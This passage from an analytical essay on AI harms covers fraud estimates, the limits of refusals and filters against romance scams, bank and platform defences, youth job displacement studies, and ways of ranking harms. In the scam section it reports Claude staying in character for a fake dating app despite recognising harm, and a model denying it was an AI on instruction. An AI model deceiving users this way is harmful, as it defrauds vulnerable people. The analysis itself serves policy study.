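Two sets of invented assumptions show how widely estimates of AI's contribution to fraud can vary, even when both start from the FBI's $893 million. If four-fifths of that money would have been stolen without AI, then AI caused about $180 million of the losses. If victims noticed AI in only one-fifth of the scams that used it, by value, and none of those scams would have worked without it, then AI caused about $4.5 billion, or 25 times as much. We can't tell from the complaints alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

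Total losses grew by 26% between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't settle the question either. Criminals may have found better ways to use cryptocurrency, scammers may have hired more people, or victims may have become more willing to report fraud.

Developers' threat reports have the opposite weakness, because a developer can see exactly how a criminal used its model but usually not whether the victim paid. It knows only about the criminals it caught and publishes only some of those cases. Adding up every company's reports would still leave out criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

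Police and developers could probably best estimate how much AI adds to fraud by matching a random sample of fraud complaints with records of the criminals' AI use. They could then measure how often AI was involved, but would still have to judge what the criminals could have done without it. For now, it is reasonable to believe that AI adds to fraud, but there is too little evidence to give a percentage.

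### Why refusals don't work well

Refusals are a weak defence against fraud because a criminal's request for a payment reminder can look just like an honest supplier's. A romance scammer's request that the model be warm and attentive to a lonely man looks equally harmless.

In Anthropic's dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. No single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. Claude stayed in character in almost all of the conversations Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but it still didn't refuse.

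Filters have the same problem. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular tools for detecting harmful content, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none of the tools flagged any of the conversations. This isn't very surprising, because such tools mostly look for content such as hate speech, threats and sexual material, and romance scammers are usually friendly.

A narrower safeguard that might help is for the model to refuse to deny that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. Unlike the fraud itself, that lie is visible within one conversation. At the time of the experiment, though, the model lied after a single instruction to have a realistic conversation without revealing that it was an AI. Even if developers fixed this, criminals could have a person answer that one question, as the dating-app studio did with video calls.

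Developers therefore have to look for patterns within an account or across several accounts. An account is suspicious if it sends payment reminders in the names of 300 different companies, or runs thousands of romantic personas with different names and the same instructions. Developers can also look for accounts that share payment cards or internet addresses. They have to accept some false alarms, because a legitimate marketing agency also writes thousands of similar messages.

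Criminals can make these patterns harder to see. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to create pictures, so no developer saw the whole business. Workers in scam compounds often paste one message at a time into ChatGPT for translation, as millions of honest people do.

A ban is most useful if it comes early. Suppose that replacing a banned account costs the scammer in the earlier example $100. If the developer closes each account after 10,000 contacts, the bans add $0.01 per contact to the scammer's costs, and the scam still makes $0.48 per contact. If the developer closes each account after 100 contacts, the bans add $1 per contact, and the scam loses money. The developer can therefore reduce fraud without catching every criminal, but it has to ban accounts quickly enough to make the scam unprofitable.

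### What banks, phone companies and platforms can do

A developer can see a scam being written, but other companies see it delivered and the money paid. Phone companies can spot a number that sends thousands of identical texts, and can block calls that display a false number. Many scams start with a "wrong number" text, so catching bulk senders can stop them before a conversation begins. This helps less once the victim has replied and the conversation has moved elsewhere.

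Social networks and dating sites can check new accounts, remove fake profiles and warn everyone a scammer has contacted. A model developer usually doesn't know who those people are. Scammers know that platforms can act against them, and Gressel and colleagues found that they quickly move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original platform can no longer see them. App stores can remove fake investment and dating apps only if they recognise them. The apps in Anthropic's case showed a special interface only while Apple or Google was reviewing them.

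Banks have the most useful power against fraud because they can stop payments. If a 74-year-old customer who has never bought cryptocurrency tries to send $40,000 to an exchange, her bank can delay the transfer and call her. It can also freeze an account that receives money from many apparent victims. An AI developer can't delay the transfer or freeze the account, even if the developer is certain that a fraud is under way.

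Banks can't stop every fraud, though. The victim often makes the payment willingly, and a scammer who has spent weeks winning her trust may have told her what to say when the bank calls. Cryptocurrency is also hard to recover once it has left the exchange. It featured in 72% of investment-fraud cases in the FBI's figures, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

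When scammers can contact people cheaply, banks have to block a larger share of payments to make a scam unprofitable. In the earlier example, a scam that cost $0.40 per contact would stop making money if banks blocked one-fifth of the payments. At $0.01 per contact, they would have to block 98%. Blocking half would still save half of the victims' money, but the scam would remain profitable at this lower cost.

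Developers may see a scammer preparing messages before anyone has received one, so they can help these companies by passing on what they find, such as the web addresses, bank details and phone numbers that the scammer puts into a model. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps. The bank doesn't need to know whether AI was involved, because holding a suspicious payment protects the customer just as well if the scammer used Claude, a downloaded model or a script written by hand.

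## Job displacement: harm from a model that works as intended

Job displacement is the main example of harm without misuse, which is harm that occurs when a model works properly and the person using it breaks no rule. An insurer that buys a model to process claims with fewer staff is the kind of customer the developer hoped for, unlike a scammer, whom the developer can treat as an intruder. But the ability the insurer pays for also makes some of its claims handlers unnecessary.

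Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent job displacement, because the requests that lead to it are legitimate. A developer could read an insurer's entire staffing plan and find nothing that violates the developer's usage rules. Making a model more reliable reduces many other risks but can make this one worse, because the insurer needs fewer people to check the model's decisions.

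AI can reduce demand for workers even when nobody sets out to replace them. Rost and Stephany (2026) point out in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that AI may help inexperienced workers the most and still reduce demand for them, because a firm can then produce the same output with fewer people. If a trainee works twice as fast with an AI assistant, her firm may hire one trainee next year instead of two.

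Developers shouldn't try to eliminate job displacement as they would fraud, because the same automation may give customers cheaper insurance and faster payouts. Few people would want to bring back lift operators. The harm from displacement depends on how many people lose work, how quickly, and whether anyone compensates them.

### From exposed tasks to lost income

Estimates of AI's effect on work often confuse exposure, automation, job loss and income loss. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up, and automation is the share that AI actually does. Job loss is a fall in the number of people employed. Income loss is the pay that workers lose, including pay lost by those who keep their jobs but work fewer hours.

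A widely used exposure measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if this would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1 and four score 0.5, its exposure is (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, and workers whose tasks take half as long may still keep their jobs.

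Suppose an insurer employs ten claims handlers for 40 hours a week each, at $50,000 a year. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could speed up 240 of the 400 hours of work |
| Automation | AI does 120 of those hours |
| Job loss | 3 jobs if the workload stays the same, or the equivalent of 1.6 if it grows by 20% |
| Income loss | $30,000 in the first year for someone who is out of work for six months and then takes a job at $40,000 |

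If the workload grew by 43%, the insurer would need all ten handlers again. Whether this happens depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Making claims cheaper to process doesn't cause more car accidents, but companies might want a lot more software if it became cheaper to write. The same amount of automation could therefore eliminate jobs in one occupation and create them in another.

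### What developers measure

OpenAI launched GDPval, a test of professional work, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best systems at the time matched or beat the human experts in nearly half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%, and developers have released much stronger models since.

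The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

The two results are compatible because the tests covered different kinds of work. GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary documents, while the freelance projects were longer and often required several kinds of files to fit together. A model could write a good section of a report and still fail to deliver a usable building design. Both launch results are now too old to show what the best agents can do.

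Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people use Claude instead of what it is able to do. Anthropic matches Claude conversations to a US government catalogue of occupational tasks, then labels the use as automation, where Claude does the task, or augmentation, where it works with a person. Because customers choose the tasks, researchers can't pick unrepresentative ones, but nobody grades whether the work was good enough to use. The March 2025 edition covered only Anthropic's consumer app. Later editions added use through companies' own software, which matters because employers are unlikely to automate a whole process through a chat window.

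### Why a test score doesn't give a number of jobs

Suppose a model handles 70% of insurance claims correctly, but nobody can tell which ones without checking. A handler takes 30 minutes to process a claim and 10 minutes to check one. Without AI, 100 claims take her 3,000 minutes. With AI, she spends 1,000 minutes checking all of them and 900 minutes redoing the 30 that are wrong. The model saves 37% of her time, not 70%. If checking each claim took 25 minutes, the work would take longer with AI.

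Employers also have to decide what to do with any time they save. Rost and Stephany studied part of this decision in a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. Some managers read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, while others read about tasks that needed judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations or handling more complicated customer enquiries.

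Managers who read about the complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also cared slightly more about having a person review the results, by 0.15 points. The jobs were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show what managers would do with a real budget, but it suggests that two employers with the same model could make different staffing decisions because they need different work done.

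### The gap in young people's employment

The best-known evidence of job displacement comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

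Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The typical person harmed is therefore probably a graduate who was never hired and who may not be able to tell whether AI was the reason. A law requiring employers to give notice of layoffs would not help that person.

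The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to compare occupations by their levels of automation, augmentation and overall Claude use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower with a one-standard-deviation increase in automation. Augmentation was not associated with lower growth, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher growth.

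The researchers present these as early descriptive facts, not proof that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the researchers' main comparison, young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference fell to 9.1 points when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

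It isn't obvious which figure is better. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the larger figure overstates AI's effect. But if AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

Government records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because hiring fell. Hiring began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot so quickly.

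### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. Remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both, while electricians and janitors rank low, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they rarely meet their colleagues.

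The researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually adopted more remote work also shifted towards experienced staff.

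Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. That timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the decline.

To test the remote-work explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using a measure from Lambert and Schindler's study. This reduced the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2 points. Also controlling for education and exposure to interest rates reduced it to 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly –19 to +3. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at how firms divided new hires between junior and senior staff up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted employed young people up to June 2026.

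Remote work and AI probably both contributed to the decline. AI alone doesn't easily explain why it began before ChatGPT, and remote work alone doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening in 2026 or why it is larger where people use AI for automation. The two may also have worked together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic separated routine office tasks from the rest of junior jobs and put them in a form that machines could read.

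The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If remote work is the main cause, employers could do a lot by training and supervising junior staff better. Lambert and Schindler think more dramatic policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause. They don't rule out that AI has strong effects on the labour market.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sharp rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Such a rise might have occurred if AI were shutting large numbers of them out of work. They used a US government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, and compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. The comparison has to be between summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage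 points higher in summer than during the rest of the year.

Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no statistically significant increase in 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

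These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a coffee shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study, while the payroll study would show one fewer young programmer. She has lost income and perhaps the start of a career. A survey may also be too small to detect a modest increase in unemployment, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that AI had no effect.

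Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Rost and Stephany cite an International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements fell in AI-exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior positions. A German study found a negative association with young people's employment that was not statistically significant, and attributed the decline mainly to the recession.

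Managers expect AI to have more of an effect. Those in Rost and Stephany's survey expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, and especially of entry-level staff, over the next two years. Firms with falling revenue were more pessimistic, which may mean that some managers blame AI for cuts they would make anyway. The survey doesn't show how many jobs are at stake, because a few large increases could outweigh many small reductions.

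On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet measure well by how much. None of these studies isolates the effect of one company's model, so a developer couldn't put a reliable number of lost jobs in a system card.

### What a developer could change

Developers have options even though the total is uncertain, and they probably have the most influence over what they build. A claims tool, for example, can explain the relevant rules and leave the decision to a handler, or it can settle the claim and send the payment itself. In its Economic Policy Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) says it is trying to build products that make people more capable, and offers business customers training alongside the technology. It suggests that employers redesign early-career jobs around AI and decide in advance how to use the time they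 save, instead of cutting staff by default.

This advice is sensible, but customers are free to ignore it. A tool that assists workers can also reduce the number an employer needs, so building assistants may not prevent job losses. Developers could aim more specifically to preserve the work that teaches people a profession. If AI handles all the simple claims, an insurer may in ten years have nobody experienced enough to check the difficult ones. A developer could offer a training mode in which a junior claims handler decides first and the model then comments.

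Pricing is a less promising option. If a claims handler costs an insurer $15 per claim and the model costs $1, the developer would have to charge 15 times as much to remove the financial reason for replacing the handler. That price would also deter a small insurer that only wanted help with a backlog, and a rival could charge $2 and take both customers. A tax on every developer would be a better way to raise prices. Anthropic mentions levies on AI use as a possible source of revenue if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but pricing isn't among the steps it suggests for firms.

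Warning people before a model's release could help if the warning were specific. A developer that expects its next model to handle most routine insurance claims could tell governments, unions and colleges a few months before launch. That would be too late to retrain many people, but it might stop a college from expanding a course in claims processing. The warning could also backfire if insurers heard about it and stopped hiring immediately.

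AI executives more often make general predictions. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Neither statement is specific enough to be much use to a college. Predicting that a product will replace half of junior office workers is also fairly effective advertising to their employers.

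Developers have done the most on **data sharing**. Economists outside Anthropic already use its Economic Index, as the payroll study shows, and Anthropic has its own method for tracking employment. In March 2026 it reported limited evidence so far that AI has affected employment. It plans to repeat the analysis, so that researchers will have a record from before any large effects appear. OpenAI has published GDPval and, in 2025, a study of how people use ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete, and wants governments to require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers.

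**Transition funding** is the most direct form of help, but so far the sums are small compared with the possible losses. According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, the company is investing $350 million in policy trials and in partnerships with governments, non-profits and academics. WBOC reports that $200 million of Anthropic's money will go to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising policies. This could be worth the money if it shows governments what works. Paid directly to workers, $350 million would replace a $50,000 salary for 7,000 people for one year. OpenAI announced a different kind of help in September 2025, saying it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and build a platform to match workers with employers.

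### What Anthropic asks governments to do

Anthropic's framework for the United States links its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs faster than usual | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for employers that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, payments for basic needs, help for the worst-affected industries, and rules on the pace of displacement |
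| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public spending on work such as care and teaching, and new taxes to pay for them; possibly a universal basic income |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The investment accounts would give people a share in economic growth, but they need time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 after ten years. Anthropic admits that the accounts wouldn't cushion near-term displacement, and says governments should therefore start them early.

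Anthropic says that if unemployment reached 10%, it would support regulations and incentives to control how quickly firms displace workers. It wants the same rules for all firms, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to others. For unemployment above historical peaks, Anthropic lists ideas to study but says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies.

The unemployment rate is a weak trigger for policy responses to the harm that researchers have found so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. If every young worker missing from those occupations became unemployed, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point. It would stay near the 5% level even after a severe setback for one generation of graduates. Anthropic says that governments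 should also watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but it doesn't specify the levels that would trigger stronger measures.

### Who should deal with job loss?

The case for leaving job displacement to governments depends on whether society can share the gains from AI, whether governments have the tools to do it, and whether one developer's restraint would change anything.

Sharing the gains is possible in simple cases. Suppose a model costing $5,000 a year replaces a worker who earned $40,000, and she finds another job at $25,000. Her employer saves $35,000 and she loses $15,000. A government could tax the employer $15,000, give it to her, and leave the employer $20,000 better off. But if she can't find another job, she loses $40,000, and the employer's $35,000 saving would not cover it.

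The gains may also go to a different country from the one that loses the jobs. When an Australian bank replaces contractors near Johannesburg, the Australian government can tax the savings but has little political reason to send the money to South Africa. Money also doesn't replace everything a job provides. Anthropic says that financial support is necessary but not sufficient, because there is dignity in work. A graduate who spends three years on benefits also misses three years of work experience.

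Governments can tax every employer, change the law and pay benefits to millions of people, which no company can do. Anthropic argues on its policy page that only governments can support workers comprehensively through job displacement. But its framework gives many reasons to doubt that they are ready. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that struggled during the pandemic, and only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

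The evidence for individual policies is uneven too. Anthropic cites good results for wage insurance in the United States and less encouraging ones in Canada and Germany. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, though shorter programmes that work with particular employers have raised incomes. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business.

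Job displacement could reduce government revenue just as more people need government help. The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. If the rates were, for example, 30% and 15%, a shift of $100 billion a year from wages to profits would cost the government $15 billion a year. Economic growth could make up the difference, but a government can't rely on that growth coming before people need help.

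The claim that one developer's restraint would not save jobs is strongest when its rivals are equally capable. If Anthropic refused to sell an insurer a claims-processing agent, the insurer could buy one from OpenAI, and its claims handlers would lose their jobs anyway. A developer six months ahead could give workers up to six more months by waiting, but it would lose sales and perhaps its lead. This is a good argument for industry-wide rules, as Anthropic proposes.

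It's a much weaker argument for doing little in the meantime. A developer can publish data on automation, pay for an independent study of displaced claims handlers, or warn a labour ministry about what its next model can do without losing the insurer's business. Governments can't easily do these things alone, because the developer has the usage records and sees the new model first. Waiting until unemployment reaches 10% would also be a poor way to test whether restraint was necessary, since many of the job losses would be hard to reverse by then.

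## Ranking harms that have no common unit

A developer with a limited safety budget has to decide what to work on first. Deaths, stolen savings and interrupted careers have no common unit, so any ranking depends on a rule for comparing them, and different rules can produce different rankings.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to cause three kinds of harm over the next year, and has $100 million to spend on reducing them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

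| Harm | Assumption | Expected loss | Share that $100 million would avert | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.1% chance of a million deaths, at $10 million each | $10 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion |
| Job displacement | 200,000 workers lose $40,000 each | $8 billion | 1% | $0.08 billion |
| Fraud | 2 million victims lose $2,000 each | $4 billion | 30% | $1.2 billion |

### Four ways to rank the same harms

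The developer could rank the harms by expected loss, the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. Catastrophe then comes first, followed by job displacement and fraud. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their efforts in proportion.

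Ranking harms by their expected cost in dollars treats a 0.1% chance of a million deaths as exactly as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. It also requires a dollar value for a life. Economists base such values on what people pay to reduce small risks, not on what anyone would accept in return for being killed. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. It isn't clear that the same value per life makes sense for a million deaths at once, which could also overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments.

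The dollar values assigned to the other harms are debatable too. Losing $2,000 hurts a poor pensioner much more than a wealthy investor. If the developer counted every stolen dollar twice for this reason, fraud would rank equal to job displacement.

A developer could also rank harms by their worst plausible outcome, whatever its probability, which again puts catastrophe first. This rule is attractive when experts can't agree on a probability and nobody could undo the damage. But a developer that followed it strictly would keep spending on catastrophe even if the probability fell to one in a billion, which would make the expected loss only $10,000. The developer would also have to decide which outcomes are plausible. Mass unemployment could conceivably lead to political collapse and war, so an analyst could give job displacement a worst case of millions of deaths as well.

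The developer can avoid a common unit by setting a separate limit for each harm. It might accept a 0.08% chance of the catastrophe, $3 billion in fraud and 150,000 displaced workers. The model in the example exceeds all three limits, and $100 million is enough to meet only the fraud limit. If every further $100 million had the same effect as the first, meeting the catastrophe limit would take $400 million and meeting the job displacement limit would take $2.5 billion. The developer would still need another way to choose which of these to pay for.

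Limits also imply a comparison between harms. A 0.08% chance of a million deaths equals 800 expected deaths. Whoever chose these limits decided to tolerate that many expected deaths but no more than $3 billion in fraud, even if they never thought of it as a tradeoff.

Finally, the developer can rank the harms by how much harm each dollar would avert. Fraud now comes first at $12 per dollar spent, followed by catastrophe at $5 and job displacement at 80 cents. For job displacement, the developer would do slightly better to give the $100 million directly to 2,500 of the displaced workers.

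If the developer instead divided the money in proportion to expected loss, it would avert only about $0.47 billion of harm, assuming smaller sums had proportionately smaller effects. More than a third of the budget would go to job displacement, where the money achieves least.

The ranking by harm averted applies only to the next $100 million. If a second $100 million spent on fraud averted only another 10% of the original losses, or $0.4 billion, the developer should spend it on reducing catastrophic risk instead. The ranking also depends on the probability of the catastrophe. Above 0.24%, a 5% reduction in that probability is worth more than $1.2 billion, and catastrophic risk ranks first. A developer therefore needs to know whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.3% to decide which harm to work on.

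Harm averted per dollar is probably the best of these rules for most spending decisions, since the point of the budget is to reduce harm. But it favours work with results that are easy to count, such as closing scam accounts, over work such as preventing pandemics. Combining the rule with a firm limit on catastrophic risk would be sensible, so that a developer doesn't keep funding cheap fraud prevention while the chance of a disaster grows.

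### Counting extinction and future people

Including the risk of extinction would change the calculation. Suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance that the model leads to the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $800 billion, or 80 times that of the original catastrophe. If $100 million reduced this probability by 0.15% of its value, it would avert as much harm as the same money spent on preventing fraud.

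Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If there would otherwise have been 100 billion of them over the coming centuries, counting their lives in the same way raises the expected loss to almost $11 trillion. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Some think a life matters equally whenever someone lives it, so extinction is bad mostly because of the future lives lost. Others think a harm needs a victim, and a person who is never born loses nothing. Even on the second view, the deaths of 8 billion living people are enough to put extinction first in this example.

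Economists often give less weight to future costs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one life today would count the same as 2.6 million lives in 500 years. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and have more later, but it is much harder to defend for lives.

The bigger problem is that nobody has evidence that could reliably distinguish the assumed probability of one in 100,000 from one in 10 million. At the lower probability, the expected loss from the deaths of people now alive would fall from $800 billion to $8 billion, the same as for job displacement. The price per life also stops making sense at this scale, because 8 billion lives at $10 million each would be worth hundreds of times what the world produces in a year.

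When harms have no common unit, a limit is more useful than a numerical weight for each harm. A developer can refuse to release a model if there is credible evidence that it could contribute to human extinction, without deciding how many scam victims would be equally bad. The developer still has to decide what counts as credible evidence, but people can at least examine the model when they debate that.

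### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. Most of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw how the group had answered, along with unsigned explanations, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

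The study used the 24 risks from the Risk Repository. For each risk in their areas of expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The table shows the levels for two of the scale's ten types of harm. Others include harms to privacy and democratic norms.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
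| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. The researchers kept these descriptions short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

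The experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). This category covers abilities that could cause mass harm, such as developing weapons or deceiving people, whether through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate fell to 12%. The estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%.

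Even with mitigations, inequality and unemployment, the category that includes job displacement, had an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm. It was one of five risks above 10%. Fraud and scams was not among the five, but no risk was below 5%, so its chance was between 5% and 10%.

With mitigations in place, the experts gave unemployment a higher chance of catastrophe than misalignment, but the difference was only two percentage points and the two estimates came from different sets of specialists. Of the 272 participants, 66 claimed expertise in inequality and job quality, and 125 in misalignment. The result is weak evidence that one risk is greater than the other, but it suggests that experts on work and inequality don't regard job displacement as a minor side effect.

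### How the scale compares lives and money

The severity scale also helps explain the high figure for unemployment. MIT FutureTech, which led the study with the University of Queensland, told participants that if a risk could cause several types of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost alone.

The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the $10 million in the worked example. The implied value also varies within the scale, from about $1 million per death at the top of the substantial level (99 deaths or $100 million) to $10,000 at the top of the severe level (a million deaths or $10 billion).

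Economic harms can reach the highest level quite easily. If 2.5 million workers lost $40,000 each, the $100 billion total would count as catastrophic. A pandemic that killed 500,000 people would count as only severe if the experts looked at deaths alone.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. They had planned to start the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. They warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

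### How far to trust the probabilities

The participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The participants also rated the risks they had chosen to work on, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the comparison isn't fair because one tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths.

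Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Readers also cannot add up the 24 probabilities, because the same disaster could count under several risks.

A developer would get a misleading result if it put these figures straight into the worked example. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, almost 20 times the probability at which catastrophe ranks above fraud. But the experts were judging all AI systems together, not one company's next model. Their figure also includes events that would cost $100 billion and kill nobody, whereas the example assumes a million deaths.

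The study is more useful for ranking risks by severity than for deciding how to spend money, because the researchers didn't ask how well particular safeguards work or what they cost. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points with mitigations, but the data can't show whether this risk is relatively easy to reduce or had further to fall because its initial rating was high.

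The ranking also depended on the question. When all the participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked only twentieth by severity. This may be partly because only specialists rated severity. A developer relying on expert opinion would still have to choose between these lists.

### Who the experts held responsible

The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. On a scale from 1 to 5, both groups received median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. The public and other people affected by AI typically received 2 or 3, even though the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

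Responsibility in this study combined three things: whether someone ought to lead the response, whether they have the skills and resources to do so, and how much they contribute to the harm. For fraud, a developer arguably meets all three criteria, though banks can do some things it can't. For job displacement, a developer contributes to the harm by selling the model but can't run unemployment insurance. The experts gave one combined rating, so a high score for developers doesn't show what the experts expected them to do.

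MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, acknowledges that guardrails on models may not be enough to address the replacement of human labour or the concentration of markets, and suggests adding labour protections and competition policy. More data wouldn't necessarily settle who is responsible, because Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values. For example, people can agree on how a claims handler lost her job and still disagree about whether the insurer, the developer or the government owes her anything.

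### What large companies acknowledge

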